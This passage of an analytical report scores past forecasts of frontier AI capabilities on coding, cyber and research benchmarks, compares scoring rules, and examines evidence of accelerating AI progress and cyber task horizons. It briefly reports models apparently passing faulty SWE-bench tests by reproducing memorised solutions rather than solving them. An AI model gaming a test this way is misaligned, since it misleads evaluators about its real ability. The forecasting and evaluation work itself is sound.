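|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from date through PC-1 ranked first, but Pimpale and colleagues used the route from date through Elo for their forecasts because nearly all public frontier models had Elo ratings, while many lacked some benchmark results. The 1.3-point gap between the two routes is small given how few frontier models the comparison included.

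A bigger weakness is that some of the prediction windows lasted only two months. Scores usually change little in that time, and a wrong slope adds little error. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer periods, yet their main forecasts extended almost a year ahead.

### What happened by January 2026

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* announced the forecasts on 24 February 2025. They covered SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the performance of the agent's starting code, and a score of 1 matches that of an expert's solution.

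For the low-elicitation forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with one simple scaffold. The scaffold gave models a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited them to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecasts also used the best public results, regardless of scaffold. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. For RE-Bench, they used METR's scores for eight models and made only a low-elicitation forecast.

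Most of the results in the next table are the best scores at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI recorded them. The low-elicitation result for SWE-bench Verified comes from a February 2026 run that used the same simple agent for every model (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

| Test and elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Closest matching result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% |
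| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 76.8% |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% |
| Cybench, low | 55% | no clear match |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 23 points too low. The best model in the February run, Claude Opus 4.5, came out the previous November, so the later test date doesn't explain the miss. According to SWE-bench, the agent was a simple loop with no special tools, which makes it at least as basic as the one Pimpale and colleagues used. But the model ran with a high reasoning setting, which let it work through a problem at length before acting, and the forecast did not account for that extra compute.

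The forecasts implied a gap of 33 points between agents with simple and elaborate scaffolds, but the actual gap was about 4. The elaborate scaffolds supplied retries and separate prompts for finding and fixing a fault. Newer models probably do much of this themselves, which would explain why the scaffold now matters less.

TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at exactly 55% on Cybench. This confirms the low-elicitation forecast only if the agent software and number of attempts were comparable. The RE-Bench comparison is also inexact, because Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers five of the seven tasks and the survey's rules allowed an agent to submit the best of many runs if the total cost stayed below that of human experts. The RE-Bench forecast was almost certainly too low, but more generous elicitation may explain part of the difference.

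Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. With high elicitation, they forecast March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, according to Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), so this forecast was off by about a month. With standard elicitation, they forecast January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a simple agent on 1 September 2026, so agents reached 90% at least 16 months earlier than forecast.

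For Cybench with high elicitation, models were predicted to reach 90% in December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. AI World reports that Mythos Preview solved every task on its first attempt, which would mean that models reached 90% by April, eight months early and at the start of the interval. They may have reached it sooner with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AI World reports that this model scored about 100% with 30 attempts at each task, while Anthropic reports 100% on single attempts at a subset of 35 tasks. If the single-attempt figure is right, models reached 90% before the interval began.

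The central RE-Bench forecast was that a score of 1 would be reached in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score about a year before the central date. This was within the interval, but the interval was nearly eight years wide and would have contained most plausible results.

### Doubts about SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench scores are precise, but they need to be interpreted with caution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Software engineers found material faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some automated tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that the problem never requested.

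That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty and found that at least one model had solved 87% of the benchmark, so it doubted that faults explained why scores had stopped rising near 80%.

Models can also pass a faulty test if they saw the solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some original problems or fixes. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, its written reasoning included a software option from the project's later release notes. The hidden tests required this option, but the problem didn't explain it.

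A model that scores 97% on 500 problems fails only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of the faulty problems are more solvable than the audit suggested, or the model had learned what the tests required. Because faulty tests lower scores and exposure to the answers raises them, the month when models passed 90% is a poor measure of when they reached a given level of skill.

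Switching to another benchmark helps only briefly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Measuring a miss in months

A miss of six points can correspond to a few weeks of progress on the steep part of the curve and many months near the top. For planning, it is often more useful to know how early or late a result arrived. If the link function is logistic, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score, rises in a straight line over time. The miss in months is then the gap between the date of the result and the date when the forecast's line reaches the observed score.

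For Cybench with high elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 66% in January and 90% eleven months later. The log-odds of these scores are 0.66 and 2.20, so the forecast rises by about 0.14 a month. The actual score was 82%, which has log-odds of 1.52. This is 0.85 above the January forecast, so progress was about six months ahead.

By the same calculation, SWE-bench Verified was three months behind the high-elicitation forecast and a year ahead of the low-elicitation one. RE-Bench, with its estimated maximum of 1.67, was about 17 months ahead. These figures are approximate because Pimpale and colleagues calculated the January scores and the 90% dates in slightly different ways, and every mismatch in elicitation also affects them.

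The error for the high-elicitation SWE-bench forecast was three months late as of January and one month late at the 90% mark. Benchmark scores jump when developers release new models, so an error measured on one date depends partly on whether a release happened just before or just after that date.

### How often results fall inside the intervals

A forecaster's 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the results. The AI Digest survey let respondents give such intervals, and between 127 and 149 gave valid ones for each benchmark. Epoch AI reports that the result fell within 87% of the intervals for both SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems) and 70% for Cybench. The average across the five benchmarks is 81%, very close to the 80% target.

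This is weaker evidence than it appears because all 130 respondents who gave an interval for Cybench were predicting the same number. If one unexpectedly strong model had come out in December, many of their intervals would have missed at once. The survey compared the group's uncertainty with five results, not almost 700.

The problem also arises when one forecaster predicts several tests. Suppose that a forecaster gives 90% intervals for five tests and three results fall outside. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least three misses is:

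10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.0086

A chance of about 0.9% would be strong evidence that the intervals were too narrow if the five results were independent. But if all five come from one new model, the three misses may have a single cause, since a model that is stronger than expected will probably exceed the forecasts on most of the tests.

If each pair of errors has a correlation ρ, then n results are worth roughly this many independent ones:

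n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, five results carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, the chance of at least three misses is about 8%, compared with about 4% when ρ is 0.5. With perfect correlation, all five results fall inside or outside their forecast intervals together, so the chance is 10%, and at least three misses in five are no stronger evidence against the forecasts than a miss on a single result.

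Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts are correlated in this way because they all used the same line from release date to Elo rating. Almost all of their data also came from models that developers had not trained to reason at length. Four of the table's five rows have a usable result, but those results are not independent tests of the method. Results from several generations of models would be more informative, although an error in the line's slope would still affect every forecast.

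### Yes-or-no scores and continuous scores

Coverage alone can't rank forecasters, since anyone can achieve high coverage with enormous intervals. A scoring rule gives one number that rewards a forecast for being both accurate and precise. For a yes-or-no question the usual choice is the Brier score:

(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For a quantity such as a test score or a time horizon, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

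CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of z or less, y is now the actual result, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for whether the result is at or below each possible threshold z. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result.

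The two rules can disagree about which forecaster did better. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives a 40% chance to a time horizon of 5 hours and 60% to 10 hours. A bold forecaster gives 10% to 5 hours, 50% to 10 hours and 40% to 100 hours. The horizon turns out to be 10 hours. The cautious forecaster gave a 60% chance that it would exceed 8 hours and gets a Brier score of 0.16, while the bold one gave 90% and gets 0.01.

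The CRPS reverses the order because it penalises the bold forecaster's 40% chance of a horizon ten times too long, which the yes-or-no question does not. The cautious forecaster's error is 0.16 at every threshold between 5 and 10 hours, which adds up to 0.8. The bold forecaster has almost no error in that range but an error of 0.16 at every threshold from 10 to 100 hours, for a total of 14.45.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) of the Forecasting Research Institute found such a reversal in practice. They asked language models to forecast quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as a country's population or treasury, and ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index. More capable models forecast better on yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy, but worse on the matching continuous questions at the longest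 range, where the correlation was −0.42.

For the four quantities that often declined during a game, Merrill and colleagues converted the models' continuous forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts and scored both versions. The correlation was −0.50 with the CRPS and 0.50 with the Brier score, so the wording of the questions didn't cause the difference. More capable models had detected growth and raised the top of their range to follow it, which left it much too high when growth stopped. The pattern also appeared with simulated epidemics, but not with series that grew in a straight line before a similar fall.

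None of these series measured AI capabilities, and the forecasters were AI models. The result is still relevant to scoring forecasts of time horizons, because horizons have grown exponentially and could slow down. Growth hasn't slowed so far, so the CRPS would mostly have penalised forecasts that were too low.

The penalty also depends on the scale. If the two forecasters above measured the horizon in doublings rather than hours, the bold one's CRPS would be about 3 times the cautious one's instead of 18 times. Doublings are the more sensible unit for a quantity that grows exponentially, because otherwise the largest values dominate the score. If a developer cares about one capability threshold, the Brier score directly measures the forecast's accuracy at that threshold. Forecasters need to choose the rule, scale and threshold in advance, because afterwards they could pick whichever combination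 gives them the best score.

### How people did by comparison

On two tests, the AI Digest respondents' median forecasts were nearly the same as those from Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curve. For SWE-bench Verified, the median was 88% and the curve gave 87%; the result was 80.9%. For Cybench, the median was 62% and the curve gave 66%; the result was 82%. The respondents did much better than the curve on RE-Bench, where their median was 1.1, the curve gave 0.73, and the result was 1.13. Some respondents had raised their forecasts after seeing OpenAI announce o3 in December 2024, but the curve was fitted with almost no data from reasoning models.

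The survey's median forecast was 40% for FrontierMath and 60% for OSWorld, and the results were 40.7% and 72.6%. Epoch AI notes that the median for FrontierMath was far too low before the o3 announcement and somewhat too high afterwards. The date of each answer therefore matters when important news arrives during a survey.

Part of the Cybench miss came from an outdated starting point. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same growth on the logistic scale from 45%, their median would have been about 71%, so the outdated figure may explain almost half of the 20-point error. Epoch AI suggests two further causes: some respondents didn't extrapolate the trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Eight people who answered the same question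 on the forecasting site Metaculus had a combined forecast of 70.3%, according to the site's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels, which reflect dangerous capabilities more directly than any benchmark score. The median probabilities were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. AI Digest eventually resolved all three as yes. The Brier scores for these medians are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

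That verdict depends on one disputed resolution. OpenAI rewrote its risk framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would resolve as ambiguous. Without that question, the average is 0.14, comfortably better than answering 50%. The answer to a question about a company's official risk level depends on whether the company announces a rise and keeps its definitions, as well as on what its models can do.

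AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave 25 January 2026 as the closing date for questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people. Those forecasts run to the end of the year, so they cannot be fully scored until then.

Some forecasts have been too aggressive. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Despite coming third in the 2025 survey, Cotra soon thought her January 2026 forecast of the 50% time horizon was much too low. The Opus 4.6 result that changed her mind could not show whether she was right, because its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours was wider than the range between her 20th and 80th percentiles (15 to 40 hours). Her stronger reason was that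 ten months of rapid progress still lay ahead.

A larger panel made a similar forecast for the 80% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best measured value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

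The superforecasters' median almost exactly matches the result of applying METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days. The more recent doubling time of 131 days would have given about 5.8 hours. The forecast in effect assumed a return to the slower trend, though the panel may not have reasoned this way.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most had been too low. In August 2025 he had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that. His forecast of 6 hours for the 80% time horizon looked on track. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median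 answer was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd explains that he often set his estimates halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster trend since 2024. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. On a logistic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that still fails nearly every problem may be only a few such steps from solving most of them.

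Todd's conclusion is broader than his evidence. Many of the forecasts he reviewed concern the same surge in mathematics and coding, so they are closer to one result than to a dozen. He also selected them after the results were known. The AI Digest survey fixed its questions in advance, and its median benchmark forecasts were about right overall. But its clearest underestimate among the five benchmarks was on Cybench, the only one that tests hacking.

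## Finding out why a forecast missed

A forecast of a test score depends on assumptions about how fast general ability will grow, how that ability translates into scores, and how evaluators will run the test. When the score is far from the forecast, the forecaster needs to find out which assumption was wrong. Forecasts for other tests need to change too if models in general improved faster than expected, but may not need to if the evaluators only raised the token budget.

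### Six causes and their signs

| Cause of the miss | Sign |
|---|---|
| The measurement changed | An older model scores differently under the new conditions |
| Chance | The miss is within the combined error of the forecast and the test |
| Inputs grew faster or slower than assumed | The general index is off its forecast path, and so is compute, spending or research effort |
| The trend had the wrong shape | The index is off its path although the inputs are not, and the misses keep growing in one direction |
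| The link to the tested skill shifted | The index is as forecast, but the score is not |
| The test did not stand for the real ability | The score is as forecast, but performance in real use is not |

Measurement is the first thing to check because nobody can judge whether a miss is due to chance if the forecast and the result concern different tests. The simplest check is to rerun an older model from the forecaster's data with the new tasks, agent software and token budget. If its score rises by 10 points, the new conditions probably explain at least that much of the miss, since newer models often gain more from a larger budget.

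Revising a test can also change whether a forecast counts as a miss by changing the error bars. When METR (2026) revised its task suite, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. But the top of its 95% interval fell from more than 19 hours (over four times the estimate) to about 12 hours (2.3 times the estimate). A forecast of 15 hours would have been compatible with the first result but not with the second.

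To judge whether a miss could be due to chance, the forecaster combines the standard errors of the forecast and the test result. If these are 10 points for the forecast and 8 points for the test result, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(10² + 8²), or about 12.8 points. A miss of up to 25 points is then within the 95% range, and it is too early to look for a cause.

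The capability index can depart from its forecast because compute and research effort grew faster or slower than assumed, or because the trend has the wrong shape. Telling these apart requires data on compute and research effort. A forecast based on release dates contains no such data, so the forecaster should also record the growth in both that the trend assumes. A wrong shape takes several results to detect because it shows up as a series of growing misses.

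### Splitting a miss in two

The two-step route predicts a general index and then converts it into a score, so a forecaster can check each step separately. The first check compares the actual index with the predicted one. The second compares the actual score with the score that the link function gives at the actual index. If the link function is y = σ(ez + f), the miss in log-odds is:

ln(y/(1 − y)) − ln(ŷ/(1 − ŷ)) = e(z − ẑ) + r

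Here ŷ and ẑ are the forecast score and index, and y and z are the actual ones. The term e(z − ẑ) is the part of the miss that comes from the index. The remainder, r, contains any shift in the link, any change in the measurement, and chance.

In the invented cyber test from earlier, the link function was y = σ(0.2(z − 160)), and the forecast for a year ahead was an index of 164 and a score of 69%. Suppose the best model a year later has an index of 169 and solves 38 of the 40 tasks, or 95%.

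| | Index | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 164 | 69% | 0.80 |
| Expected at the actual index | 169 | 86% | 1.80 |
| Actual result | 169 | 95% | 2.94 |

In percentage points, the index explains 17 of the 26-point miss and leaves 9 unexplained. In log-odds, it explains 1.00 and leaves 1.14, so the unexplained part is slightly larger. Log-odds are the better scale here because the same gain in the index adds fewer percentage points as scores approach 100%. Dividing the unexplained 1.14 by the slope of 0.2 gives 5.7 index points, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

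The remainder may still be luck. A model with a true success rate of 86% would solve at least 38 of 40 tasks about 6% of the time. With 160 tasks, the chance of scoring at least 95% would be less than one in 1,000, and a shift in the link would be a much more likely explanation. The index is also uncertain. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a 5-point gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty about a single model.

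Results on other tests help explain why a forecast missed. If the index is ahead of its forecast, scores on most of the tests linked to it should be higher than expected too. If only the cyber scores are higher than expected, developers have probably improved cyber skills specifically. This comparison works only if the index excludes the skill being tested. Otherwise, a jump in cyber ability also raises the index, which hides part of the change in the link between the index and cyber scores.

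Comparing forecasts that share a step can help narrow down why one missed. Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified using the same line from release date to Elo rating. The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high, and the low-elicitation forecast was 23 points too low. An error in the shared line would have pushed both forecasts in the same direction, so most of the 23-point miss must come from the step that converts Elo ratings to benchmark scores or from how the score was measured, such as the high reasoning setting used in the later test.

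### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

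The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to an online summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its values are not directly comparable with those of the public index. The test for acceleration fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes. Bot Mutiny reports that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

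When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less certain.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. If so, the input that changed was research effort, and a forecast based on compute alone would have missed it. Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Publishing them might not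 have settled the matter, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project treated METR's estimate as evidence that its own model had been wrong. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress. In their model's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. They looked for faults in the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusions.

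The size of this miss is uncertain. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR said that a figure as low as 1.3 would not surprise it, and the same calculation from 1.3 gives about 1.2. A forecaster who revises a model to match 1.7 exactly could be fitting it to error in METR's estimate.

### Why one fast year may not be a trend break

A year of unusually fast progress can come from a one-off jump. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year and then gains 28 in one year. Its growth rate may have doubled, or one especially strong model may have added 14 points to the usual growth. By the end of the following year, the total gain over the two years will be 56 points if the rate has doubled, or 42 if there was only a jump.

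Anthropic's Mythos models are a larger class than its earlier Opus models, so a forecast could miss because of a one-time jump at Mythos rather than a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support that explanation. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, rules that explanation out.

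The results from the unreleased models are still consistent with a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the data fitted well with a slope afterwards 1.63 times the earlier one. That slope would be about 25 points a year instead of 29. The difference is small compared with the error bars, and dprkay noted that the apparent acceleration could even be noise that happened to match people's expectations.

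The cause of a miss may also be older than it looks. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) argues that this acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If so, each company sped up once, at different times, rather than the industry's best score speeding up twice. On this reading, Anthropic got its gain from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, and AI's help with research need not be the main cause of the later acceleration.

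These explanations imply different future scores. If the cause is a delayed gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's scores should stay on a straight line at the new, steeper slope, as nostalgebraist thinks OpenAI's have since 2024. If AI is speeding up research and improving as it does so, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

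Epoch AI's study of trend shapes includes two useful checks. Epoch removed each observation in turn to see whether the best-fitting shape changed, which shows whether the apparent break depends on one model. It also filled in values between releases, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise seem to be progressing faster.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of how well the company's models predict text before reinforcement learning, measured by average loss per token (log-perplexity). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare this measure and use it in shared safety standards.

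In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the loss record of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. They fitted two straight lines to the record, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Under the usual scaling law, the loss should fall more slowly over time if compute keeps growing by a constant factor. A faster fall therefore suggests that compute, data or training methods improved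 faster than before, but it can't show which.

The figure of seven also depends on how slowly the loss fell in earlier years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, and the recent rate is only about three times that.

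gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no lasting change in the pace of research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, according to gw, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements at about the time of the break. The rapid fall would then be a period of catching up and would slow once the backlog was used up. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

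According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the recent rate, and almost three years at the earlier one.

A change in measurement could also have distorted the curve. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 100. If the old tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00. If the new one divides it into 90, the loss per token is 1.11, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Failing to correct for this could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the early trend too flat, but it can't explain a fall that began in 2026. Mowshowitz also notes that the set of test code is small. The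 philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

A forecast can miss even when its loss curve is correct, because the relationship between loss and capability changes. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That later training can have a large effect. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

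Ivanov (2026) estimated how much the link between loss and ability drifts for open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best score among such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. A link fitted a year earlier would therefore have missed about half of the year's progress. The same may not hold for the leading companies' closed models.

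In 2026 the link between loss and ability seems to have moved the other way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR noted in December that OpenAI's loss had broken from its trend, while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, had not. A forecaster who used an old link function to convert the steep fall in loss into ability would have predicted too much ability. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Until someone tests this explanation, the loss data are better evidence that something changed in pretraining than that dangerous capabilities will arrive seven times sooner.

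### Benchmark tasks and work inside companies

A test score can match the forecast and still be a poor guide to what models do in practice. The time horizon has this problem because METR's tasks are, in METR's words, "self-contained and well-specified", with success criteria that a program can check. Work inside a company often depends on unwritten knowledge, and colleagues decide whether the result is good enough.

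Naam compared benchmark and workplace horizons using an OpenAI post about how AI is accelerating its research and the model card of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He estimated that the best 80% benchmark horizon on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

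Much of this difference comes from comparing the industry's best model with the models that OpenAI and Google measured. When the models match, the ratios are the smaller ones mentioned earlier, 33 and 41. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of 110 days. If the gap stayed constant, a forecaster could add that delay to the forecast. Naam argues that it is growing, in which case the forecaster would need a separate trend for workplace ability.

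The benchmark horizons in this comparison are uncertain, because Naam converted them from ECI scores. The conversion is especially uncertain above 16 hours, where METR considers even its direct measurements unreliable. Errors in the human completion times for benchmark tasks add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. On its own, that would leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained.

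Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections he received, could explain more. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks in a company's records, perhaps because a necessary file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With the logistic curve for time horizons and b = 1, its 80% horizon would be a sixteenth of its 50% horizon on the possible tasks, instead of a quarter. The impossible tasks would therefore make the measured 80% horizon four times shorter, even though the model was no less able.

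The measured length of a task also depends on whose time is used. In METR's trial on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own experienced staff would need, while the benchmark used people new to the project, the companies would rate the same work as much shorter. An eightfold difference here, combined with the fourfold effect of impossible tasks, would account for almost the whole gap.

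These objections concern what the ratio means, and benchmark success still isn't equivalent to useful work. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes by recent agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. If that share were the same at every task length, no model would have an 80% horizon by the maintainers' standard. METR cautions that the agents might do better with more elicitation or human feedback.

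The gap probably also differs between dangerous tasks. Someone trying to break into a computer can often see at once whether an exploit worked, which makes the task more like a benchmark than like office work. Someone planning months of laboratory work gets feedback much more slowly. Forecasters therefore can't apply Naam's 33-fold ratio to every threat. To find out whether the gap is constant, they need to measure something closer to the harm in question across several generations of models.

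## The cyber forecasts and the models of spring 2026

The best-documented test of a dangerous-capability trend came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both new models did much better than either trend implied.

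Neither figure was strictly a dated forecast. AISI calls its fitted curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It published the 8-month estimate in December 2025, in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It made the February estimate internally and reported it in May, alongside the results that exceeded it. Anyone who uses these curves as forecasts adds the assumption that the past rate will continue. Governments and companies often have to plan on that assumption, so it is still worth checking how well it held.

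### How AISI measured the trend

AISI's narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained exercises in skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). It has 96 tasks. For comparisons with older models AISI uses 70 of them, of which only 8 are at expert level, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

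AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It gave each model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task so it could compare results across years. It estimated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI got the doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024 by fitting an exponential curve to the most capable models of their time. It then refitted the curve with each model left out in turn and got doubling times from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so no single model determined the slope. But this check can't detect an error that affects many models at once, such as wrong estimates of how long the longest tasks take humans. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

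### Extrapolating to April 2026

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a little over six months later. If the horizon starts at 16 minutes and doubles every d months, after t months it should be:

h = 16 × 2^(t/d) minutes

| Doubling time | Expected 80% horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| 8 months (November estimate) | 28 minutes |
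| 5.0 months (highest with one model left out) | 38 minutes |
| 4.7 months (February estimate) | 40 minutes |
| 4.1 months (lowest with one model left out) | 46 minutes |

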